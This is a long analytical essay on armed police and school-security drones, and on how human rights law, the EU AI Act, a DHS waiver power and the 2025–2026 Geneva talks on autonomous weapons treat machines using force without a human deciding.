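The control-room team includes a tactical commander, usually someone with hostage-rescue experience, and people who talk to the police and the teachers at the scene. The company aims to respond in five seconds, reach the attacker in 15 and incapacitate them within 60, according to Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. Roebuck reports that the company will ask the police before using force but will not wait for an answer in an emergency. A police commander will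 rarely have time to understand the question within the 15-second target, so employees of a private company will often make the decision to use force, whereas in Dallas a police chief made it.

The company has a better argument for speed than the Dallas police had. Nobody can sensibly propose waiting while a gunman is shooting children, and police may take minutes to arrive. In Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, officers took 77 minutes to move in and kill a gunman who murdered 19 children and two teachers. The difficult decision comes a little earlier, when a pilot sees someone holding what may be a gun. That person could be a plain-clothes police officer or a student with a toy.

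Nobody had used the drones in a real school shooting by May 2026. The company has shown them to officials in drills with actors and dummies, but a drill in an empty school doesn't test whether a pilot can pick out the attacker among hundreds of running students. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant quoted by Blad, calls the idea impractical and would first ask a school whether it had done everything more likely to prevent deaths. The service costs about $8 per student a month, or about $163,000 a year for a school of Deltona's size, and that money could pay for other precautions.

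Legislators have so far mostly dealt with funding. Florida and Georgia each approved about $550,000 for trials, and in May 2026 Louisiana was close to approving a similar measure. That month, the US House appropriations committee said schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems". This condition restricts the type of weapon, but not who may order a pilot to use it.

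Police drones are already common. San Francisco police drones made about 1,122 flights between January and August 2025, for patrols, investigations, training and emergencies. Under its policy, the department avoids arming them. In 2022, a Los Angeles SWAT lieutenant said his department had no armed robots or drones, but would "cross that bridge when we come to it".

### The approval rules compared

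In each case below, a person steers the robot and triggers any force it uses. Robots that choose whom to attack would raise further questions under human rights law.

| Rule or practice | What allows force | Who approves it | Must police try alternatives first? | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | Grounds for deadly force, with any available weapon | The police chief approved this attack | SWAT considered several, but did not try them all | A grand jury examines police shootings |
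| San Francisco, rule of 29 November 2022 (abandoned) | An imminent risk of death to the public or officers | A few high-ranking officers | Yes, unless officers conclude that they would fail | Annual public report under AB 481 |
| San Francisco, current policy | Nothing allows deadly force by robot | Nobody can approve deadly force | Does not arise | A log of each robot use and an annual public report |
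| Campus Guardian Angel, 2026 | An attacker shooting people | The company asks police, but won't wait in an emergency | It tries talking if the armed person is not shooting | Live information to police during the attack |

The Dallas police had no special approval rule for robots, so the Dallas row describes what people did. The lack of a rule left a lot to Brown's judgement. The abandoned San Francisco rule would have named the approving officers before an emergency, so a SWAT team would have known whom to call and the public whom to hold responsible.

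### Does distance save lives or make force easier to use?

The case for armed police robots is strongest when an officer would otherwise have to approach a gunman. Borchardt thought an officer sent down the Dallas hallway would be killed. Supporters of San Francisco's rule also argued that robots might reduce police killings, because officers often shoot when they fear for their own lives. An officer watching a screen can take time to see whether a man is reaching for a gun or a wallet.

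Civil-liberties groups answer that the safety robots give officers also makes force easier to use. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2016) accepts that a remotely controlled robot might be justified in an extraordinary case like the one Dallas police described, but worries that police might be tempted to send one to the much larger number of lesser incidents. Remote operators also see and hear less than people at the scene, their signal may fail, and someone may hack the robot. The ACLU supports a complete ban on armed police drones, which can go more places than ground robots and so may tempt police to use them more often.

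The article defending the Dallas police shows how quickly proposals for armed robots can expand beyond emergencies. It starts with the case of a man who had killed five officers and ends by suggesting that police use robots with Tasers for routine traffic stops.

Experience up to 2022 gives that fear limited support. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, recalled predictions of doom after Dallas, but said he had heard little about police using robots against suspects until San Francisco considered the issue. He pointed out that bombs can damage buildings and hurt bystanders, which makes them too risky for many city police forces.

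That explanation is less reassuring for pepper gel, Tasers and ramming drones, which don't have the same drawback. Stanley expected the danger of overuse to be greater with less-lethal weapons, because police think less is at stake. Oakland gave up the shotgun but not the pepper spray, and the school drones carry no lethal weapons. It is too early to say whether police will overuse such machines. Councils will find out only if they require reports of every deployment, including those in which police don't use the weapon.

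If a robot keeps officers out of danger, as police argue, their own safety is no longer a reason to kill. Whoever approves the force should have to say who would be hurt if the police waited another ten minutes. In Dallas, Brown could name the officers guarding the corridor. At a traffic stop where a robot goes to the car window and the officer stays safely behind, waiting may put nobody at risk.

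## Does human rights law let a robot decide to use force, even in a declared emergency?

In international human rights law, too, a central question is whether anyone would be hurt if the police waited. If nobody is controlling the robot, its software has to make that judgment. No human rights treaty mentions robots, so lawyers have to apply rules written for police officers. Those rules would allow a robot to decide to kill in very few circumstances, and declaring an emergency adds almost none.

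### The rules for police officers

The main text is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a United Nations crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. It isn't a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many of its key rules as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, investigated unlawful killings for the UN from 2010 to 2016. In an April 2014 UN report, he explained that force must be necessary. For lethal force, this means that officers can't achieve their aim without it, they use no more than they need, and the threat is immediate, "a matter of seconds, not hours".

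Force must also be proportionate. Shooting a fleeing thief is unlawful even if it is the only way to prevent the escape, because the thief's life matters more than the arrest. Officers may fire at people only to meet grave dangers such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Heyns applies this last test to bombs and drone missiles as well as guns.

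Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to obey. They may skip the warning if it would put somebody at undue risk or would clearly be pointless.

Finally, the authorities must plan operations so that officers are less likely to have to shoot. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, believing honestly but wrongly that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1995 that the soldiers' decision to fire did not violate the right to life, but the poor control and organisation of the operation did. With an autonomous robot, much of the planning would fall to programmers and the officials who chose where to send it. A state could therefore violate the right to life through decisions made long before the robot encountered anyone.

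Heyns also concluded in a 2016 report, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that police may not use automatic fire because they have to justify every shot separately. A sailor who switches on an anti-missile gun approves a whole burst at once, and that kind of approval can't simply carry over to shooting people.

### A man who may be surrendering

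Suppose an armed robot is watching the front door of a house from which a man has fired at police. The officers are behind a wall and the neighbours have left. The man comes out holding a pistol and hears an order from the robot's loudspeaker to drop it. He stops, turns slightly and begins to bend his knees. He may be about to put the pistol on the ground, or to crouch and fire.

| What the robot must judge | Why it matters | What could mislead it |
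|---|---|---|
| Is he holding a weapon? | Without one, he may threaten nobody's life | A phone or a tool held like a gun |
| Does he mean to fire? | The threat must be imminent | Putting a gun down can look like taking aim |
| Has he understood the warning? | He needs time to obey it | He is deaf, or speaks another language |
| Whom could he hurt? | Damage to the robot is not a threat to life | An officer or a child is outside the camera's view |
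| Would anything less stop him? | Killing must be strictly unavoidable | A relative on the phone is close to persuading him |
| Is the danger over? | Each shot needs its own justification | He has collapsed with the pistol still in his hand |

Engineers would have the most trouble testing whether the robot can judge the man's intentions and tell whether less force would stop him. Both judgments depend on what this particular man wants and what he would do if the police treated him differently.

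Robots with very accurate software could still shoot many people who were surrendering. In an invented example, 1,000 armed people face such robots, of whom 950 mean to surrender and 50 mean to shoot. If the software classifies 98 per cent of each group correctly, it identifies 49 of the attackers but also labels 19 of the surrendering people as attackers. If the robots shot everyone labelled as an attacker, more than a quarter of those shot would have been surrendering. Police officers also mistake surrendering people for attackers, but a high accuracy score clearly isn't enough to show that a robot is safe.

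In this example, the robot shouldn't fire, whatever the man intends, because everyone else is out of danger and the most he could do by shooting at the robot is destroy it.

### What an emergency changes

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on these rights, lets a government suspend some of them during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must proclaim the emergency officially, go no further than the situation strictly requires and inform the other states that have joined the treaty. It can suspend freedom of movement to impose a curfew, for example, but not the right to life in Article 6, which forbids arbitrary killing.

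A robot patrolling during a curfew could therefore treat a man in the street as someone the police may arrest, but not as someone they may shoot, even if he ran away. The Basic Principles go further than the treaty by allowing no exceptions to their rules for political instability or any other public emergency.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) explains that an emergency may still be relevant to whether a particular death was arbitrary and to how much the state had to do to protect life. The Committee's independent experts monitor the Covenant, and courts take their interpretations seriously but don't have to follow them. If an earthquake had cut off a town, for instance, it might be reasonable that no negotiator arrived. But a shortage of officers doesn't make anyone more dangerous, so it can't justify shooting someone who threatens nobody, even if a government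 argues that the shortage forced it to send armed robots.

The Committee adds that governments may not use an emergency to weaken the procedures that protect life, including the duty to investigate killings and punish those responsible. A police force would still have to preserve the robot's recordings and explain why the robot fired.

The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its courts could not enforce these articles directly. An American family would therefore usually have to rely on the Constitution and other domestic law.

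The UN Human Rights Committee also says that states should not build and field autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", even in wartime, until someone has shown that using them would respect the right to life and comply with the rest of international law. States should therefore hold back even if critics haven't proved a weapon unlawful, though this isn't a complete ban. The Committee doesn't say who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the condition would achieve little if police departments or manufacturers decided for themselves.

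### When soldiers do police work

Governments often send soldiers onto the streets in an emergency. The Basic Principles apply to soldiers who exercise police powers, and the UN Human Rights Committee likewise counts soldiers on law enforcement missions as law enforcement agents. A robot doesn't come under the rules of war just because it belongs to the military and a soldier activated it.

Those rules apply only if there is an armed conflict, which Heyns calls a question of fact. Within a single country, lawyers generally look for sustained fighting between the government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Riots and isolated attacks aren't enough, whatever the president calls them. Even during a civil war, a soldier who confronts looters at a supermarket is doing police work unless the looting is part of the fighting.

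The distinction matters because soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. The right to life continues to apply in wartime, but the Committee generally does not consider a killing arbitrary if it complies with the law of armed conflict. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a thesis at Leiden University, accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules on fighting in wartime, but says people should still make decisions in which values conflict. A government that wanted to use such weapons against rioters would therefore have a reason to call the riot a war.

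An autonomous gun guarding a power station might be programmed to fire at anyone who crosses the fence. This would be unlawful during a riot, because somebody can cross a fence without threatening anyone's life. The rule would also fail during a civil war, when the gun might lawfully fire at rebel fighters but would have to tell them apart from a family looking for shelter or a rebel trying to surrender.

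### Heyns's case against autonomous police weapons

Heyns considered armed police machines in a second United Nations report in 2014. Companies were already offering drones that could fire electric darts or control crowds. A German company had developed equipment that released tear gas automatically if people ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area.

He argued that a state owes more to the people under its protection than to its enemies in war, so police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances and intentions before using force. He doubted that autonomous weapons could determine how much force to use, given their limited ability to interpret human intentions and subtle behaviour. He also pointed out that uncrewed systems generally can't capture anyone. If a man drops his pistol, an armed drone can't handcuff him as a police officer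 could and can only keep its weapon pointed at him.

Part of this argument also applies to remotely controlled weapons. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reports that Heyns told the UN General Assembly such systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", including helping people in need. In 2016, after Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb delivered by a robot, he warned that remote control distances the police from the public they have to protect. He considered autonomy worse, however, and concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. The ACLU said that year that force by fully autonomous robots was "an entirely separate issue" from remote control, and one that the country was far from ready to contemplate.

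Heyns also objected on grounds of dignity. He thought that sending machines against striking miners, even with less-lethal weapons, could easily be seen as treating the miners as less than human. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues more generally that an autonomous weapon reduces people to data points and can't understand the value of the life it takes.

The argument about ability depends on evidence and may weaken as software improves. The argument about dignity doesn't have this problem, but it is less persuasive on its own, because someone shot by a panicking officer isn't obviously treated with more respect than someone shot by a machine. Supporters of Heyns can reply that an officer can be questioned, tried and punished. Human Rights Watch points out that states have a duty to prosecute gross violations of human rights. If nobody intended or could have foreseen a robot's shot, prosecutors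 may have no one to charge.

An autonomous robot would also remove a safeguard that matters most in an emergency, an officer's ability to refuse an unlawful order. The Basic Principles protect officers who refuse such an order to use force. They also deny the defence of "following orders" to officers who knew that an order leading to death or serious injury was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. A government that wanted to fire on peaceful protesters would normally need many people to obey, but with autonomous robots it might need only the few who could change the settings.

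### Does a machine without fear make a better police officer?

A robot has no life to lose, so unlike a frightened officer, it could let a man raise his pistol and wait to see what he does next, even at the risk of being shot. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made a similar case for robot soldiers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Heyns had accepted by 2013 that such machines would typically not act out of fear, panic or revenge. The robot's ability to wait is the best reply to his argument, because a few more seconds could save people who are surrendering, confused or holding a toy.

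But it mostly supports holding fire. When only the robot is in danger, its ability to wait is valuable because it removes the need to shoot.

If a man is pointing a pistol at a hostage, a robot can't wait without risking the hostage's life. The robot doesn't fear for its own safety, but it still has to judge whether he is about to fire or is lowering the gun. A supporter of lethal autonomy would need to show that the robot makes that judgement better than a person, and its lack of fear doesn't show this.

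An officer steering the robot from another room is also out of danger, so remote control offers most of the same benefit while leaving the decision with a person. Its main disadvantage is delay. If the man turns the pistol towards the hostage and pulls the trigger within half a second, an autonomous robot might save the hostage when a remote officer could not. Supporters of autonomy are right to raise this problem, but software also has the least time in that situation to notice that the man is giving up.

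An officer watching the man might instead authorise the robot to fire only if the man aimed at the hostage in the next few seconds. The officer would have judged this particular man and the threat he posed, leaving the robot to recognise the movement and time the shot. It is arguable whether this satisfies the Basic Principles, because the robot might mistake the man putting the gun down for aiming it. It is still much easier to defend than letting the robot choose whom to shoot.

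A mistake by a robot armed with pepper gel or a Taser would be less likely to kill, but the law still demands judgement. The UN Human Rights Committee allows less-lethal weapons only when gentler measures have failed or clearly would fail. It calls for strict independent testing and restricts the weapons' use to trained law enforcement officials, which a robot acting alone can hardly satisfy. A state that authorises private companies to use potentially lethal force remains responsible for them and must strictly limit their powers, which matters for companies that fly drones at school gunmen.

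The German tear gas system shows why a simple trigger isn't enough, because a person who ignores the warning may be deaf or running from a fire. Heyns wanted panels with no commercial or police interests to test such weapons in realistic conditions, including darkness. He also warned that once a weapon is labelled "less lethal", officers may stop asking whether they are using too much force.

Robots have safer uses that don't require them to decide whether to hurt anyone. They can carry a phone to a gunman, light up a room, shield an officer or keep a camera on a door for hours. Their lack of fear is a good reason to send them on these jobs.

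### The EU's AI Act and its emergency exceptions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers policing but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a military system comes within the Act if police use it, even temporarily. A government that sent an army robot to control a riot would therefore have difficulty relying on the exclusion.

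The Act's main duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which does not expressly include armed robots. It does include systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or movements. A robot that used such data to assess whether a man was surrendering would probably count, but a cruder robot that fired at anyone holding a gun might not, unless another category covered it.

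Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

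Under the emergency exception in Article 46, a national regulator may authorise a high-risk system before the usual conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authorisation lasts for a limited time while the assessment goes ahead. When there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, police may start using the system without authorisation, but must request it during or after use without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, police must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

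The regulator may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. The exception therefore postpones the assessment, but the duty to meet those requirements remains. However, police who start using a system before the assessment may discover a fault only afterwards, and discarding the results would not help anyone the robot had already shot.

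The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. One restricts police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with exceptions such as an imminent threat to life. Even then, police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's match. A robot that shot a man because it had matched his face to a wanted list would clearly be acting on the kind of evidence that is insufficient under the Act.

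### Homeland Security's waiver

Law enforcement was the most common use of AI in 2025 at the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration and border agencies, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The article also describes extensive use of biometric tools such as facial recognition. The department banned certain uses of AI in a January 2025 directive, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. CDO Magazine lists improper profiling and unlawful or improper mass surveillance among the banned uses.

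MeriTalk reports that in 2026 the department gave its chief AI officer power to waive any requirement of the directive, including these bans. The officer must consult the relevant officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons. As MeriTalk describes it, the power doesn't depend on an emergency, so it is broader than the European exception. The Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives a senior review of an autonomous weapon, but MeriTalk mentions no similar requirement for the department's waivers.

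The revised directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. American courts treat shooting a suspect as a seizure, so this rule would seem to stop a robot from deciding on its own to fire. The directive also requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights or safety. But both rules are requirements of the directive, so on the reported wording the chief AI officer could waive them.

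The officer can't waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. For a shooting, the most important remaining limit is the Constitution's requirement that force be reasonable. That requirement limits when officers may use force, but courts haven't had to rule on whether a person must make the decision. A waiver could therefore remove the department's clearest rule against leaving that decision to a machine. Neither Nextgov nor MeriTalk reports that the department has such a robot or plans to buy one.

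Neither the European exception nor the American waiver authorises anyone to use force. In most of Europe, a killing by police must be absolutely necessary under the European Convention on Human Rights, and in the United States it must be reasonable under the Constitution. Either power would let an official run a robot's software, but would not permit the official to let the robot kill a man who was putting down his pistol.

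## Which safeguards do international proposals set against machines acting alone?

Police robots are subject to rules on force that governments agreed on long before anyone considered arming robots. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether autonomous weapons used in war need their own rules. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

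On 4 September 2026 a group of experts from the member states adopted a report containing "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a United Nations meeting the following week that the group had met for 30 days over three years. No state blocked the report, and Russia, China and Britain all welcomed it. The report is not a treaty and creates no new legal duties. Parts of it repeat existing law, which still binds states, and the rest describes what a future agreement might contain.

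The experts had provisionally agreed on most of the safeguards in a December 2025 draft. In den Bosch changed some of them in the last weeks, and those changes are directly relevant to emergencies.

### What each safeguard is meant to prevent

In December the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed to prohibit the use of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and of any weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Whether the second rule prohibits a weapon depends on the circumstances. For example, users may be able to predict the effects of a drone that hunts missile launchers in an empty desert, but not beside a motorway. The commander has to know what else the drone might hit, but doesn't need to know which launcher it will hit.

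The December draft also included a paragraph against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations (2026), he said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, with good reason, because an army in trouble is likely to use whatever weapons it already has.

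**Limits on targets, area, duration and scale** deal with a weapon that searches so widely, or for so long, that its commander no longer knows what is in its path. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had already recommended limits on targets, duration and scope in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December draft adds a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself.

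Limits on a weapon's search area, search time and number of attacks reduce mistakes even if its software never improves. Suppose that in every 100 square kilometres, one civilian lorry an hour looks enough like a launcher for a drone to attack it. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for an hour has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting such a lorry. If it searches 100 square kilometres for three hours, the chance is 95 per cent. If it is allowed only one attack, it could still hit one lorry but not a second.

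The draft sets no figures for any of these limits, so a government could let a drone search a whole province for a week and claim to have limited it, although the attack might still break the law.

**Means to intervene or deactivate** are for mistakes that somebody notices in time. Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon can disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could build a drone with no radio receiver, provided it destroyed itself after an hour. Self-destruction would protect a farmer who might otherwise find the drone the next day, but not the people it was about to hit by mistake. During the final week of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

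**Self-destruction and self-deactivation.** A weapon that nobody can recover may stay dangerous after its mission. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines distinguishes three remedies. A self-destructing mine blows itself up, a self-neutralising one has a mechanism that makes it inoperable, and a self-deactivating one stops working when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out.

That protocol also sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or guns. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and with a backup mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may therefore fail only once in a hundred times. A manufacturer can test mines against these limits, but not against "timely", which might mean one second for a ship's gun and several minutes for a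 slow drone.

A weapon may work well only in the conditions its designers expected. The Patriot computer that mistook a British jet for a missile in 2003 used criteria that nobody had adjusted for Iraq. In December the experts called for tests that include realistic simulations, and for a new review whenever a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

This part of the text later became stronger. By July 2026 it called for tests in realistic and variable environments and for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This means investigators should be able to reconstruct what a weapon did and why. None of those four words appears in the December draft. Some delegations objected that the words weren't agreed legal terms, so In den Bosch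 kept them in September but added explanations of what they required.

Under the draft, states should train commanders and operators, give them displays they can understand, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". These measures are aimed at operators who don't know what a weapon will do or who trust it too much.

Under the December wording, states were supposed to ensure that people understood a weapon's abilities and limits, but by September they only had to ensure that people *could* understand them. In den Bosch reasoned that understanding is difficult to guarantee. However, a navy can test its sailors' understanding, and states might satisfy the new wording by providing a manual that nobody reads. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires at least one responsible person to actually understand the weapon.

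One proposed safeguard is a responsible human chain of command, without which there may be nobody to answer for an attack. The December draft requires states to hold individuals accountable and affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It also calls for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting a machine identify, select and attack targets.

### No exception for emergencies, and no rule for coordinating machines

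The December draft has no provision for governments to set the safeguards aside in an emergency, and no equivalent of the waiver that the US Deputy Secretary of Defense can sign. An emergency exception would make little sense for the prohibitions, because they restate law written for war.

The measures are more flexible. Most are things that states "should" do, and human control has to be "context-appropriate". A captain under missile attack can argue, usually reasonably, that the context calls for automatic fire. A commander who sends drones to look for targets in a town can use the same phrase with much less justification, and the draft includes no test for telling the two claims apart.

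According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record, just before the experts adopted the report, that its definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if its crew normally approves each shot. A navy therefore couldn't ignore the safeguards just because it hadn't switched that mode on.

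Police robots mostly fall outside the CCW talks. The convention applies to armed conflict and, since states amended it in 2001, expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A police force that surrounded a gunman would instead have to follow human rights law and its own country's rules.

No clause in the draft expressly addresses a machine that directs other machines. The closest provisions are the limit on changes to mission parameters and the requirement to operate weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control". A coordinating computer could be placed below the people in that chain. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in March that chains of command "will and must always be human" (*Statement on Box V*, 2026).

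Taken literally, that could stop a computer from recalling a drone about to hit a bus, so it should apply only to the authority to attack.

Coordination also weakens the numerical limits. If a commander allows each of twelve drones two attacks, the group can make 24. If a coordinator can call up replacements, the group can keep attacking after every original drone has reached its time limit. Limits on area, time and attacks therefore need to apply to the whole group, but the draft doesn't specify this.

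### What the Red Cross and the campaigners would add

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It sees the rule on effects that users can't anticipate and limit as essential to banning unpredictable weapons. But the July draft didn't ban targeting people, and it dropped an earlier restriction to military objects.

The ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The rule depends on what the weapon looks for, so it would prohibit a gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence but not a weapon that searches for tanks, even though tanks have crews.

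The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The ban would apply "in all circumstances", which could put some defenders in greater danger. A small garrison about to be overrun at night, for example, might have too few soldiers to operate every gun and see no civilians near its walls. But a gun that fired at every human shape would also kill attackers who had dropped their rifles, and perhaps the garrison's own returning patrol. Remote control would ease the shortage of soldiers and reduce the risk of such killings, if the garrison had even a few people to operate the guns.

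The ICRC's other addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Unlike a programmed description of a tank, a decision to treat that bus as a target is out of date once the soldiers get off.

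Automatic defence against missiles could continue under this rule. Small drones are more difficult, because a commercial drone that an army has fitted with a grenade is arguably a military object by nature but may look the same on radar as a photographer's drone. A base that wanted to shoot at such drones automatically would first have to keep civilian drones out of the area.

In den Bosch mentioned neither addition when he summarised the adopted report. In late November, the ICRC was still asking states to prohibit weapons that directly target people, according to Anews.

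Stop Killer Robots makes similar demands, but would ban every autonomous weapon that people can't meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch asked for assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. That requirement is stricter than the December draft, which covered only "significant" changes by the system itself. It would stop a coordinator from sending drones after targets it chose itself, but might also stop it from recalling them.

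Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". In September, Türkiye and the chair described the text as referring to "control and human judgment". A government could argue from that wording that software may supply the control, although Human Rights Watch has since described the report as affirming human control.

### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in an unintended way. The United States launched a broader Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The declaration calls for much the same ability, plus rigorous testing, training against automation bias and senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses.

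Both cover military AI in general, so they apply more clearly than the Geneva text to an unarmed computer that directs armed drones. Their weakness is that they refer to unintended behaviour, when an operator also needs to be able to stop a weapon that is working as designed if the design is wrong. The Patriot computer, for example, applied its criteria as programmed when it misclassified the British jet.

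| Text | Weapons that target people | Stopping a weapon or attack | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law of armed conflict | No special ban, but no attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are surrendering | People must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Yes, though not every state has joined every treaty |
| Geneva experts' December 2025 draft | No special ban | People can deactivate the weapon, or it can disable itself | No, except where it repeats existing law |
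| ICRC proposals | Ban | Keep the experts' measures | No |
| Campaign groups' demands | Ban | Keep the ability to deactivate the weapon | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No special ban | Disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way | No |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No special ban | Disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way | No |

The experts' September report has the same legal status as their draft.

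### Does existing law already suffice?

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters article on ThePrint. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that the law of armed conflict applies to the use of any weapon system. If a weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians in a given place, using it there is already illegal, even without a new treaty.

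Russia told the United Nations in September that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions on autonomous weapons, which it said could considerably reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, an outsider could hardly ever show that a state had too little human control over its weapons.

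The American argument works well against the draft's general prohibitions but less well against its practical safeguards. A ban on using autonomous weapons to attack civilians adds nothing to the existing ban on attacking civilians. But the law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when states wrote the 1996 mines protocol, and they still added the 30-day and 10-per-cent limits because manufacturers couldn't tell from the general rule what to build. An engineer designing a stop function for a drone now has the same problem. Numerical limits for software would go out of date faster than those for mines, so states would have to revise them more often.

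States that want a treaty also argue that present law leaves an accountability gap because it places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. A treaty would not make machines legally responsible either, but it could require every state to name the person responsible for each attack, which would make it harder for an army to blame the software.

Türkiye joined the consensus but told the United Nations that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that "must" in the report reflects only the duties each state already has, so the same sentence could require different things of different states.

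Türkiye has a point about constant control. Nobody can directly control the last ten seconds of a drone's dive once the enemy has jammed its radio, and the ICRC would still allow automatic fire at missiles. It is harder to decide which phases do need a person, and Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, didn't name any. Its reading would apparently let a state exercise all of its control before launch, even if the drone then spent hours searching.

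The American and Russian governments were more cooperative in September than their opposition to a treaty suggests. The American delegate told the United Nations meeting that the revised text was a strong enough basis for further work and that his main concern was whether it stated the law accurately. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Delegates reached consensus partly by leaving out what those delegations wouldn't accept.

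### The November conference and the consensus rule

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. Before the one on 16–20 November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted a one-year deadline for a binding protocol. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

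The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. (Some other reports use "elaborate".) The change matters because governments could keep their promise by developing a voluntary code of conduct.

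Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The new mandate goes slightly further than more discussion, since the experts are supposed to produce an instrument, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028.

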